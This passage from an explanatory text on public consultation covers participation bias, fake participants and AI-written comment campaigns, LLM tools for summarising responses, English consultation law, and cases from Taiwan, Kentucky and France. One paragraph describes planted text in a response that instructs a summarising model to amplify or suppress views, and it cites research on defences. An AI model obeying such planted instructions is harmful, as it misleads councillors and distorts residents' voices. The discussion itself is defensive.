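Reweighting can correct for some of the imbalance. Suppose 400 homeowners and 100 tenants take part in the town's conversation, and 60% of the homeowners and 30% of the tenants favour Riverside. Riverside then has the support of 270 of the 500 participants, or 54%. But tenants make up 40% of the town's adults and only 20% of the participants. If each tenant counts as 2 people and each homeowner as 0.75, support for Riverside falls to 48%.

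The correction assumes that the tenants who took part think like those who did not. If the 100 tenants mostly had insurance and the absent ones mostly did not, doubling the weight of those 100 would still underrepresent the views of uninsured tenants. The council also needs to know which characteristics matter and to ask participants about them. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise too, by about as much as losing 100 of the 500 participants.

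Random selection tackles the problem at the invitation stage. The council could write to 5,000 residents chosen by lottery, then draw 100 of those who accept so that the group matches the town on age, neighbourhood and housing. The most vocal residents would be no more likely than others to be invited. But if only 250 accept, they will be unusually willing to give up an evening, and some will need payment or childcare. Random selection also costs more per person and excludes most residents who want to speak.

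A council can combine the methods, because Polis does not require open recruitment. Gelauff mentions a project that used Polis with a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults. For the flood scheme, an open conversation could collect arguments and proposals, and a random sample could then vote on the most important ones. Tessler and colleagues reweighted their online volunteers and found similar results, which is somewhat reassuring.

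Polis's consensus score is less sensitive than a simple count to how many people from each side take part, because it doesn't take group size into account. If twice as many Riverside supporters had joined and voted in the same proportions, the scores would hardly have changed. But enough Mill End residents must take part for the software to identify them as a group. If only three join, Polis will probably place them in another group.

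### False participants and letters written with AI

Making a platform easy to join also makes it easy to cheat. Polis usually recognises participants by a cookie, a small file in their browser, so someone who deletes it can vote again as a new person. In the three-statement example, suppose a Riverside landlord creates 20 false participants. They vote like Mill End residents on most statements, so Polis puts them in the smaller group, but they agree with "Protect the shops first" and disagree with "Publish all the flood records". If the groups otherwise stay the same, the shops statement's score rises from 0.30 to 0.52 and the records statement's score falls from 0.41 to 0.28, so a divisive demand now looks like common ground.

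Letters and emails are open to similar abuse on a much larger scale. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have charged fees on new gas heaters and encouraged people to buy electric ones. The district had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns.

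A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished as GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, confirmed the number of comments from public records. The headline goes further than the evidence. The article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI, and Planning Magazine reports that the agency never definitively concluded that AI wrote the comments. Insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, according to the consultant behind the campaign, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge.

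It is just as uncertain whether real people sent the comments. The agency contacted roughly 175 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. These replies are good evidence that some comments were false, but they can't establish what share of the 20,000 were, because people who had never written to the agency may have been more likely to reply, out of surprise, or less likely, because they took the enquiry for spam. CiviClick's chief executive said that the company had contacted more than half a million people to find supporters. Canary Media reports that advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud, but no formal investigation had started at the time.

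A similar dispute took place in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026. The journalist Miranda Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters about a rule phasing out gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. The oil company Chevron gave the group about $150,000 in the same quarter, but the group did not say what the money was for. Staff at the local air regulator recommended delaying the rule by a year.

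A letter written with AI can be genuine. A Mill End resident who struggles with written English may ask a chatbot to turn her notes into a letter, and the council should read it like any other. It is wrong, however, to use someone's name without permission or to invent a person. Officials used to spot organised campaigns by their identical wording, but a language model can word every letter differently. Software that detects machine-written text would not solve this problem, because it would flag the resident's letter and miss one that an impostor typed by hand.

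Identity checks deal with the wrong more directly, and the California agency is considering a system to verify that submissions come from humans. A test that only shows somebody is human would stop bots but not people using other people's names. Asking for a passport or a utility bill would stop more fraud but would also put off honest residents. If such a check deterred 10% of the 400 homeowners and 40% of the 100 tenants, tenants would fall from 20% of the participants to 14%. Some people may also hesitate to criticise the council or their landlord on a site that has their name.

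A cheaper option would be to post a single-use code to every household. At £1 per letter, reaching all 12,000 households would cost £12,000, about 0.1% of the flood budget. The platform could check that a code was valid without storing who had received it. A landlord could still collect codes sent to empty flats, and adults who live together would have to share a code or ask for more. But creating 20 false participants would require stealing 20 codes, rather than spending an evening deleting cookies. For a small survey about park benches, even this may not be worth the effort.

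### What councillors may infer from the results

Suppose a councillor reads that publishing the flood records won 65% support in both groups. She can fairly conclude that participants who disagree about the site can agree about the records, which is a good reason to put the idea in a motion. But the result doesn't show that 65% of the town wants the records published, so she should not tell the chamber that "residents have decided".

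She should also ask how unusual the result is. In Gelauff's data, about 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. Majority support on Polis is therefore normal, and a statement without it may be more informative. Before concluding that nobody cares about a subject, she should check whether a moderator rejected statements about it or the software rarely showed them.

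The council can make such checks easier by publishing the opening statements, any rejected statements with the reasons, each group's votes, and the number of people who saw each statement. Gelauff recommends that organisers analyse the complete data themselves after voting closes. The engineer could rank the statements by total support, by Polis's score and by lowest support in either group. If the same statement came first each time, councillors could rely more on its top ranking. If not, they would have to say which kind of support they think matters and why.

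The percentage of participants who agree with a statement matters less when the statement reports a fact. If one Mill End resident writes that her street flooded in 2009 and none of her neighbours claimed on insurance, the council can look for photographs, fire-service records or old newspapers. Her report would deserve checking even if every other participant had clicked "disagree".

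## Summarising consultation responses with language models

The Mill End resident who remembers the 2009 flood may have written to the council instead of using the platform. Her letter would be one of the 8,000 consultation responses, which would take 400 hours to read at three minutes each. Public bodies have usually handled this many responses by reading a sample, giving a team several months or hiring consultants. Two British government tools now use language models to do most of the sorting. The teams that built them have published detailed evaluations, which are useful because they identify some of the tools' mistakes and show which kinds the tests could not have detected.

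### How Consult sorts responses

The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built a tool called Consult. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the manual method it replaces. Analysts read some of the responses and list the themes, or points that several people make. A team then reads every response, assigns it to the themes that fit, and counts the responses under each theme. Consult follows a similar order for each question.

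1. It proposes themes. According to the official transparency record, DSIT's *Consult*, a language model judges whether each response supports the proposal, lists topics from batches of responses, merges topics that overlap and rewords them neutrally.
2. Officials edit the list. They see the proposed themes, a longer list from before the final merging, and some example responses. They can merge, split, add or rename themes.
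3. The model assigns each response to as many themes as fit.
4. Officials check the assignments. A screen shows them one response at a time with the tool's themes already ticked, and they change any ticks they disagree with.

Officials can then use a dashboard to see how often each theme appears and to read the responses behind it.

A neutrally worded theme such as "price of the scheme" would cover both residents who think £10 million is too much and residents who think it is too little, so the count means little until someone separates them. Editing the list of themes is the most important step, because the model cannot assign a response to a theme that is missing from the list. The Scottish officials who first tried this step found it slow and mentally demanding. According to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the team is still testing Consult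 on a few live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027.

### What an F1 score measures

The evaluations mostly report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number. Precision is the share of the tool's marks that are right, and recall is the share of the true mentions that it finds. Suppose 400 of the 8,000 flood responses mention damage to shops, and the tool marks 420 responses with that theme, 320 of them correctly. Its precision is 320 out of 420, or about 76%, and its recall is 320 out of 400, or 80%.

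Precision = 320/420 = 0.76

Recall = 320/400 = 0.80

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.78

A perfect tool scores 1. A tool that marked all 8,000 responses would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.05, giving an F1 of about 0.1.

The total can be nearly right even when many of the marks are wrong. Here the tool wrongly marks 100 responses and misses 80, so it reports 420 mentions instead of 400. This would not badly mislead councillors who only want to know roughly how many people raised the subject, but a resident whose letter was missed has more reason to complain.

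The Consult evaluations average the F1 scores of individual responses. If a reviewer ticks themes A and C and Consult ticks only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The "true" answer is the reviewer's opinion, so the score measures agreement with an official rather than accuracy in any stricter sense.

### Three live tests of Consult

Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, with just over 2,000 responses and six open questions. The second was a call for evidence by the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers the third, on disability benefits.

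| Consultation | F1, Consult against reviewers | F1, reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier evaluation) |
| Water | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups of reviewers) | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

In the Scottish test, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Officials called its results "nearly identical" to those of people, according to the BBC's *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers*. They were mainly referring to the ranking of themes, in which most themes moved by only about one place. But the top two themes changed places on the one question for which Makinson and colleagues give full counts. Consult found theme A most common, with 318 mentions to theme B's 277, while the reviewers found theme B most common, with 329 mentions to theme A's 250. On two other questions, one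 theme moved five places.

The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. It also reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups of reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is biased towards Consult, which could match either group, while each group could match only the other. Consult still did better on F1 scores, which are a fairer comparison.

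In 22 hours, the experts could have spent less than two seconds on each of 50,000 responses. At the Scottish reviewers' median of 23 seconds per response, they could have checked about 3,400, so they must have relied on a sample. The Independent Water Commission (2025) also reported that more than 96% of its 50,114 responses came through four campaigns and only 1,605 through its own online form. Its policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations. This was sensible, because long technical documents need expert readers, but it meant that software did more of the reading of responses from the public than of submissions from the companies they were complaining about.

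The benefits evaluation was the largest, with 125 people reviewing 87,738 responses to individual questions. They left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, whereas two reviewers of the same response gave identical themes only 65% of the time. However, the 65% figure comes from the first phase of the work and Consult's 73% from the second, after experts had given more feedback on the list of themes. That feedback may have made the list clearer, which would make it easier for anyone to agree.

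For responses from an outside campaign, Consult's F1 in the first phase was 0.46 against one set of reviewers and 0.42 against the other, and the two sets of reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored about 0.86 against a single reviewer. The tool is unlikely to have become twice as good between the phases, so the list of themes or the way people reviewed probably changed, which suggests that such changes can greatly affect the score.

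### Checking with the tool's answer in view

Reviewers in the Scottish and benefits tests saw Consult's ticks before they decided, so automation bias may have raised its scores. Another British tool, the Consultation Analysis Tool, has been through both kinds of test. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a data science and AI research institute, developed it using Google's Gemini models. The tool goes through the responses several times, in a different order each time, and merges the themes it finds. It then assigns a theme to a response only if most of its models agree. Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, reported in April that the department had rolled it out.

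The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares the tool's analysis of consultation responses with people's in two ways. In the blind tests, people analysed the responses without seeing the tool's analysis. In the non-blind tests, officials started from the tool's analysis and corrected it.

| | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool had found | 75% | 90% |
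| F1 for assigning responses to themes | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Automation bias probably explains part of the gap, but the tests also used different questions and people with different training. Crowdsourced workers helped label many of the blind responses. On the three questions that the department's own researchers labelled, the blind F1 averaged 0.82. The tool's true performance probably lies between the two columns. Consult's scores might also fall in a blind test. In an early trial described in its transparency record, Consult matched a senior official's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for two policy advisers.

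Half of the themes that the transport tool proposed in the blind tests matched nothing on the human list. Some may have been invented, and others may have been real points that people had missed. The evaluation cannot separate them, because it used another language model only to check whether pairs of themes matched.

The department also tested whether the tool was less accurate for some groups of people. It compared F1 scores for 3,612 responses to three questions by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and first language. Together these characteristics explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores. The only statistically significant differences were small and favoured Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents over white ones. This is only partly reassuring, because the respondents were recruited through the website Prolific. Only 7 had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70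 or over, too few to analyse. The test also used themes written by people, so it could not detect whether the tool would leave out some groups' concerns when generating themes itself.

The benefits evaluation partly fills that gap for disabled people. Consult's F1 was 0.82 whether or not respondents reported a disability. Reviewers marked 4.4% of responses in each group as fitting none of the listed themes.

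Both teams warn against reading the counts too literally. People choose whether to respond, so in its guidance the Department for Transport prefers "a dominant view was" to an exact percentage. Its tool also gives a range for each theme, but the range accounts only for chance in who responded, not for the tool's mistakes. In the flood example, 420 marks out of 8,000 would give a range of roughly 4.8% to 5.7%, which looks precise even though almost a quarter of the marks are wrong.

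### Points that only a few people make

Suppose 16 of the 8,000 responses mention floods at Mill End that never led to an insurance claim. This may be the most useful fact in the consultation for choosing between the sites. Suppose also that each of the 16 makes two other points, and that the tool finds those but misses the floods. The F1 for each of those responses falls from 1 to 0.8, which lowers the average over all 8,000 by 0.0004, too little to change a published score of 0.78.

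The checks on rankings would not reveal the loss either. The benefits evaluation left out any theme that fewer than 5% of responses mentioned, on the grounds that rare themes affect the overall interpretation less. That may be true of opinions, but a fact can matter a great deal even if only one person reports it.

A random check of 200 responses would probably miss the point too. Each of the 16 has a 97.5% chance of not being in the sample, so the chance that none of them is in it is about

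0.975^16 = 0.67

Officials would need to read about 1,370 responses to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would take between 14 and 68 hours at the rate of the Department for Transport's reviewers, who spent one to five hours on every 100 responses when checking for missing themes. The department's method for working out how many responses officials should read is designed to give a 95% chance of catching the main themes, which takes far fewer responses. Officials cannot simply read the cases where the model has low confidence, because the department found that its models had almost total confidence in every assignment it tested, including the wrong ones.

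Officials could find rare points with less reading if they looked where such points are likely to be.

| Check | In the flood case | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read what the tool could not place | Read every response marked "Other" or "No reason given" | Misses rare points in responses that also fit a common theme |
| Search for decisive facts | Read every response that contains "claim", "uninsured" or "photograph" | Someone has to think of the right words |
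| Ask for facts separately | Add a question about floods that the council may have no record of | Some people will put the answer elsewhere |
| Add test responses | Mix in 20 invented responses with unusual facts, and remove them afterwards | Invented facts may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Let people check their own | Publish each response's themes under a reference number | Few people will look |

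The Scottish results support the first of these checks. Reviewers marked 793 responses as "Other", meaning that the response made a point missing from the list, while Consult did so only 47 times. About a third of the time that reviewers added "Other", it replaced the label "No reason given". Suppose the tool gives that label to 500 flood responses and 10 of the 16 are among them. Officials who read all 500 would find those 10, while a random sample of 500 would contain one on average. Reviewers also said that most of the missing themes had been in the tool's longer list before the final merging, so officials should read that list carefully.

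If all 20 test responses reached the final list of points, the council could be fairly confident that the tool misses fewer than about 14% of facts like these. A tool that missed 14% would find all 20 only about one time in twenty. The council could not be confident about other kinds of facts.

The transport tool also searches directly for what its makers call "golden insights", points that only a few people mention but that may matter for policy. Across the live consultations with comparable data, officials' final lists contained 749 of them, and the tool had already found 90%. But officials made those lists by correcting the tool's list after reading a sample of responses, so a rare point missing from both the tool's list and the sample would not count as a miss. The feature is still worth having, because the engineer can read a list of fifty such remarks in a few minutes and may recognise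 an important one.

### Minority opinions in written summaries

A language model can turn the 8,000 responses into a page of prose, so councillors may never see the theme counts. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of 18 models on this kind of task. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, including ones about tariffs and tipping, and had the models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers then trained a small model to imitate these ratings, so they could score far more summaries than people could read.

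To study minorities, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for a question on tariffs and about 0.02 for an open question on how AI changes people's lives. The researchers also used software to identify unusual opinions, regardless of whether their writers expected most Americans to disagree. The average gaps for these opinions were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For opinions chosen at random, the gap was at most 0.002, so the smaller size of the minority groups does not explain the result.

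These gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's. A good summary should also leave out some unusual opinions, such as one from a person who uses AI to help brew kombucha. The gap for self-described minorities is still worrying because it ran in the same direction in every model. A council that used such summaries for every consultation would slightly under-represent minorities each time, and the errors would not cancel out.

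The summaries also stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions to work from. The models date from 2025. Newer ones may make better use of 8,000 responses, but the council should test this before relying on it.

One partial remedy is to summarise each group's responses separately. The transport tool can already produce separate lists of themes for supporters and opponents, or for organisations and members of the public. If the council had separate summaries for Riverside and Mill End, responses from the larger neighbourhood could not obscure those from the smaller one. Uninsured tenants might still be a minority within Mill End, so somebody has to decide which groups should have their own summaries.

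### Invented arguments and planted text

A model can also attribute to people things they did not say. Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026), in *The GDN-CC Dataset*, studied contributions to the Grand Débat National, the French government's 2019 consultation. They wanted to make long, muddled contributions easier to group and count, while leaving later analysis to simpler methods that people can inspect. Their method splits a contribution into single points, labels each part as an observation, a proposal or a reason, and rewrites each point so that it makes sense on its own. Five annotators trained in political science worked through 1,231 contributions and corrected rewrites produced by four language models.

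Lequeu and colleagues examined 100 rewrites that the annotators had needed to correct. In 72% of the errors, the model had added analysis or a conclusion not in the original, despite instructions not to. In only 12%, it had misunderstood or omitted something important. The sample contained only corrected rewrites, so these percentages do not apply to all rewrites.

In the flood case, a resident might write, "Our street flooded in 2009 and nobody claimed." A model might summarise this as "The council should favour Mill End because the insurance data understate its risk." The inference is reasonable, but the resident did not make it, and she may even prefer Riverside. If the model did this to all 16 letters, the councillors would read about 16 supporters of Mill End instead of 16 reports of missing data.

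Lequeu and colleagues used the corrected rewrites to train a small model, Gemma-2-9B. They report a 2% rate of added analysis for this model, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1, a much larger commercial model. The small model's most common fault was oversimplifying, which seems less harmful than inventing an argument. It can also run on a public body's own computers, so the body would not have to send residents' letters to an outside company.

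Lequeu and colleagues then used small trained models to process almost 240,000 contributions, after removing duplicates and any text longer than 600 characters (about 100 words). Excluding longer texts is reasonable for a research dataset, but a council could not do the same, because a resident who describes three floods in detail will need more than 100 words. Rewriting everything in one style puts fluent and clumsy writers on a more equal footing, but as the researchers acknowledge, it can also remove feeling and nuance. A councillor may need to know that people are frightened as well as what they propose.

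Someone can also write a response to manipulate the model's summary. A Riverside landlord might hide a sentence in a letter that instructs the model to report strong support for protecting the shops. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied such planted text in the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using opinions from a 2023 British deliberation experiment. Planted text can amplify one view, suppress others or redirect a statement meant to express a group's consensus. How well it works depends on how opinion is divided and on the style of argument. The thesis also tests defences, including software that detects planted text and a step that converts opinions into a fixed structure before the model combines them.

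A single response containing planted instructions to the model might distort a summary, whereas an AI-written comment campaign needs thousands of false letters to look like public opinion. The risk should be greatest when a model processes many responses together, such as when proposing themes or writing a summary. If it assigns themes to one response at a time, a planted instruction can corrupt only that response's label. Officials can also compare the summary with the number of responses that mention each theme. If the summary describes strong support for protecting the shops but only 5% of responses mention them, officials should look for the reason.

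### What would happen without the tool

Seth Lazar and Manuali doubt that language models can settle conflicts of interest fairly. Lazar also objects to using them to summarise public responses. He worries that summaries lose nuance, that models invent content, and that a rare but informative response can disappear. The evidence supports each of these worries to some degree. Whether they justify avoiding the tools depends on what officials would otherwise do.

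People also disagree about what a response means, as the F1 scores between reviewers show, and they get tired. In Consult's early trial, the two policy advisers made procedural errors in 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping part of a response or misplacing a label. The usual manual method can also miss rare points. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends building the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses, and a list built from 200 of the flood responses would have the same 67% chance of leaving out the unclaimed floods. Readers who then read all 8,000 could still notice the point and add it, but the department acknowledges that officials sometimes analyse only a sample of a very large consultation. If they read 800 of the 8,000, they would have about a 19% chance of seeing none of the 16.

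One difference between a model's mistakes and people's is that a single model applies the same blind spots to every response, while six reviewers with different blind spots will partly make up for one another. The Scottish question with the reversed ranking seems to be an example. Of the 148 themes that reviewers removed, 84 were theme A, and of the 216 they added, 70 were theme B. Consult seems to have consistently applied theme A too broadly and theme B too narrowly. Consistent mistakes are also easier to correct, because officials who notice one can reword the theme and rerun the tool within hours. A team that had spent three months reading would be very reluctant to start again.

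Lazar's worry about nuance is harder to answer with better software, because officials who read the responses learn things they would not learn from a table of themes. The Scottish officials checked every response themselves, but the government expected to stop doing this for major consultations, according to the UK government's *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. DSIT's record mentions unresolved legal concerns about whether officials will still properly read and consider all the responses, as consultation law may require.

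If a consultation receives 300 responses, the council should probably read them all, which would take about 15 hours. For 8,000, the tool seems good enough to count the common points, and the council should spend some of the time it saves on reading responses. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation, or roughly £40,000 to £70,000.

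Councillors can do some of the reading themselves. If each of the 23 read a different 50 responses, chosen at random, each would spend about two and a half hours reading. There would be a 92% chance that at least one of them came across a letter about the unclaimed floods, and she could then ask the engineer about it before the vote.

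## Turning consultation results into a reasoned decision

A councillor who finds a letter about unclaimed floods can act on it only if the choice of site is still open. Before inviting comments, the council should therefore state what it has not yet decided, how much weight the responses will carry, and who will reply to them by what date. For the flood scheme, the invitation might read:

"We have £10 million and can build at Riverside or at Mill End. We have not chosen. We also considered grants to flood-proof homes in both areas, but they would leave the roads unprotected. Your responses will inform the choice but will not settle it. The 23 councillors will vote on 14 May, and the chair of the flood committee will publish replies to the main proposals by 28 May."

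Residents who think they are voting will feel cheated if the less popular site wins, and residents who think the council has already chosen may not write at all. In England, parts of this notice are also a legal precaution.

### The Gunning criteria

English courts judge consultations by four criteria. Stephen Sedley, then a barrister, proposed them in *Gunning*, a 1985 case about two schools that Brent council wanted to close.

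1. The public body consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It gives enough reasons for a proposal to let people consider it and respond intelligently.
3. It allows enough time for them to do so.
4. It takes the responses conscientiously into account when it decides.

The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014) endorsed all four. Central government had cut funding for council tax relief, and Haringey wrote to 36,000 poor households about a scheme that would make most of them pay about a fifth of their bill. The letter implied that the cut left no alternative. It did not mention raising council tax, reducing services or drawing on reserves of £76.8 million, although 58% of English councils had absorbed at least part of the shortfall. The court declared the consultation unlawful because people could not respond intelligently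 without at least a brief account of the other options and why Haringey had rejected them. That is why the flood notice mentions grants. The ruling came too late to help the households much, since the scheme had been running for well over a year and the judges did not order a new consultation.

A judge quoted in 11KBW's *Consultation* accepts that a public body, such as a council, can consult on a preferred option as long as it has not closed its mind to changes.

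Councils have no general duty to consult, but a council that chooses to consult must do so fairly. In *West Dulwich Action Group v LB Lambeth* (2025), the High Court applied the same requirements to voluntary and compulsory consultations. The council's name for the exercise may matter, though. Local Government Lawyer's *Public Law Case Update Q2 2025* describes a Court of Appeal ruling that the Home Office's talks with policing bodies about new regulations were not a formal consultation. But a council would be taking a risk if it relied on the label "engagement" to avoid these requirements for a deliberation platform open to every resident. The notice should say plainly whether the exercise is engagement or consultation.

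Claimants rarely win on procedure alone, because they normally have to show that something went "clearly and radically wrong" with the process as a whole. The fourth criterion causes more trouble for a council that uses software to read consultation responses.

### Whether a machine summary is enough

The duty of conscientious consideration has limits. In *Transport Action Network Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2025), the High Court rejected campaigners' complaint that ministers had not properly considered their case for reducing car use instead of building roads. The judge relied on an earlier ruling that decision-makers must take account of the majority view but need not adopt it or consider every detail. They must know everything legally essential, and there should be evidence that they considered the important points.

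None of this requires councillors to read 8,000 letters. The fullest recent discussion of summaries is in the High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). The government had cancelled the visa of Joseph McQueen, an American, and he asked the immigration minister to restore it. The supporting material ran to 213 pages, including a handwritten plea and letters from his family. The minister read only his department's 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons. Two lower courts held that he should have looked at the originals, partly because a plea can lose its force in someone else's retelling.

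The High Court disagreed. A minister may rely on a summary if it is accurate and fully covers the essential content. But the department's mistakes count as the minister's own, so a summary that omits a fact he was bound to consider can invalidate his decision. The judges also approved earlier warnings that a summary may be unsuitable where it would weaken an argument, and that the minister needs to read some submissions himself.

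On its face, this test concerns what a summary contains, not who or what wrote it, so an accurate machine summary might pass. But the reasoning behind the test fits software less well. The court allowed ministers to rely on summaries because the law treats a department's collective knowledge as the minister's. Officials had presumably read McQueen's papers before condensing them. If a language model sorts 8,000 letters and officials read 200, nobody at the council knows what most of the other 7,800 contain, so there is no human knowledge of them to treat as the councillors'. An English court would not have to follow the Australian ruling.

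Two English cases show what kind of omission can lead a court to cancel a decision. In 2017 the London mayor's policing office decided to close 37 police stations. Local Government Lawyer's *Decision to close 36 police stations in London lawful, Divisional Court rules* reports that the judges called the office's summary of the consultation "not adequate" but let 36 closures stand. They cancelled only the closure of Wimbledon station, because the office had not considered a suggestion to wait until it had assessed the effect of new technology. Paul Kohler, a law lecturer who had survived a violent attack at home thanks to officers from that station, made the suggestion in a response for the local Liberal Democrats. The Consultation Institute's *Further reflections on the Kohler v MOPAC case* says the judges paid close attention to whether the deputy mayor had read his response.

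In West Dulwich, residents gave Lambeth council a 53-page presentation against a scheme to restrict traffic. Local Government Lawyer explains that some officers received it, but the people who wrote the report on which the council based its decision did not, and the report never mentioned it. The court held that the council had acted unlawfully by failing to consider the presentation, which contained new accident data, and later quashed the scheme. The council did not lose for going against the respondents to an earlier survey, about two-thirds of whom had been unhappy with the proposals.

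These cases suggest that a council faces more legal risk from missing a decisive point than from miscounting a common one. Because the published tests of summarising tools mostly measure common themes, a high score on them would be little help in court. The council would have a better defence if it could show that officials had searched for rare but important facts.

No court has yet tested the use of AI in a consultation, according to The Consultation Institute, a training body. The Institute recommends that officials be able to trace every summary back to the submissions. Its *AI in consultation analysis* is stricter than the case law, concluding that if an AI summary omits or misdescribes what people said, conscientious consideration "has not taken place". Kohler's case suggests that a court would first ask whether the omission mattered. The Institute sensibly advises officials to treat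 the output as a first draft, separate out co-ordinated responses before analysing the rest, and record the checks. DSIT similarly describes Consult's output as an initial stage, after which analysts have to do more work.

Britain's new safeguards for automated decisions do not apply where a person is meaningfully involved, so Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, considers challenging such decisions under the older duty to inquire, which comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside. It requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need. A councillor who knows that summaries tend to omit rare points but does not ask about them might breach this duty. Bad advice can also lead a court to quash a decision. Solicitors Journal's *Beyond GM v Secretary of State* reports that in June 2026 the High Court quashed regulations on gene-edited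 organisms because officials had repeatedly misadvised the minister.

One inexpensive safeguard is to let people correct the summaries of their own comments. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes a local plan consultation in which software summarised each comment as the person submitted it, and they could amend the summary before it went to the councils. Someone who reported a flood would notice if the summary mentioned only her views on cost. But a later step that merges thousands of summaries could still lose her point. The most cautious course is for people to read every response even when AI helps summarise them, as one government did in the case described in the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026).

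### Uber in Taiwan

The law gives officials little guidance on what to do with a consultation result once they have considered it. Taiwan's best-known experiment, vTaiwan, shows how much depends on political will. It began in late 2014, when the minister Jaclyn Tsai asked volunteers from the civic-technology group g0v to create a way for the public to discuss new laws. Ministries that took part promised to answer questions online within seven days, but they did not promise to enact what participants agreed on.

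In the summer of 2015 vTaiwan opened a Polis conversation about UberX, a service in which people without taxi licences drove passengers in their own cars. Participants first divided into supporters and opponents of Uber, but over about four weeks they converged on several points, including that passengers should have insurance and that the government should use the new competition to improve taxis. Officials then put these points to Uber and the taxi associations at a meeting broadcast live, which made it harder for either side to claim full public support.

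In May 2016 the government pledged to turn the agreed points into rules, and later that year it created a new class of taxi that passengers could book by app and that did not have to be yellow. Drivers still needed a professional licence. Uber did not immediately join. Parliament raised the maximum fine for unlicensed services to NT$25 million, and Uber suspended its service in February 2017, returning two months later through car-rental companies. It moved its drivers into the 2016 taxi class only after the rules changed again in 2019. The consultation probably shaped the rules, but Uber came to follow them in large part because of fines and further regulation.

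By 2018 vTaiwan had discussed 26 issues, and by its supporters' count the government had taken some action on about 80% of them. That is a loose measure, and officials had helped to choose the issues. Use of the platform then declined. Tsai had left office in 2016, volunteers were tired, and the pandemic stopped their weekly meetings. No ministry had to use vTaiwan or act on its results, and Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to set it up, called it a "tiger without teeth". The government's own platform, Join, has lasted better. The responsible ministry must reply formally to any petition there that collects 5,000 signatures. That duty did not depend on one sympathetic minister, though it may not be the main reason Join survived, since Join also had official staff.

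### Bowling Green's 2,370 popular ideas

Warren County, Kentucky, whose seat is the city of Bowling Green, expects its population to double by 2050. For about a month in early 2025, the county asked residents on Polis what they wanted for the area. About 7,890 people took part, equal to roughly a tenth of the city's population, though anyone in the county could join. They submitted almost 4,000 distinct ideas and cast more than a million votes. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort the ideas into topics and write a report. Popular suggestions included attracting more medical specialists and reusing empty shops.

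The turnout was impressive for an unpaid online exercise, but the results were less useful for making a choice. About 2,370 ideas, or 60% of the total, had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. The average participant cast about 130 votes and so judged only about 3% of the ideas. Participants did not have to choose between a new clinic and a new park, or say what they would pay for either.

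Officials treated the results as advice and passed them to volunteer groups working on the county's plan for 2050. That was reasonable, since people drafting a long-range plan need ideas more than final decisions. But the county had not committed to accepting or rejecting particular ideas by a set date, so a resident whose suggestion won 90% support has no obvious way to find out what happened to it. With 2,370 popular ideas to choose from, an official could also find public support for almost anything the county already wanted to do.

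### A promise in France and a duty in Belgium

Both problems also arise without software, as two assemblies of randomly chosen citizens show. In 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests, President Emmanuel Macron set up a convention of 150 people to propose socially just ways to cut France's emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations.

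The convention produced 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends. Ministers and parliament weakened others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. The government and its critics have since published very different counts of the proposals carried out.

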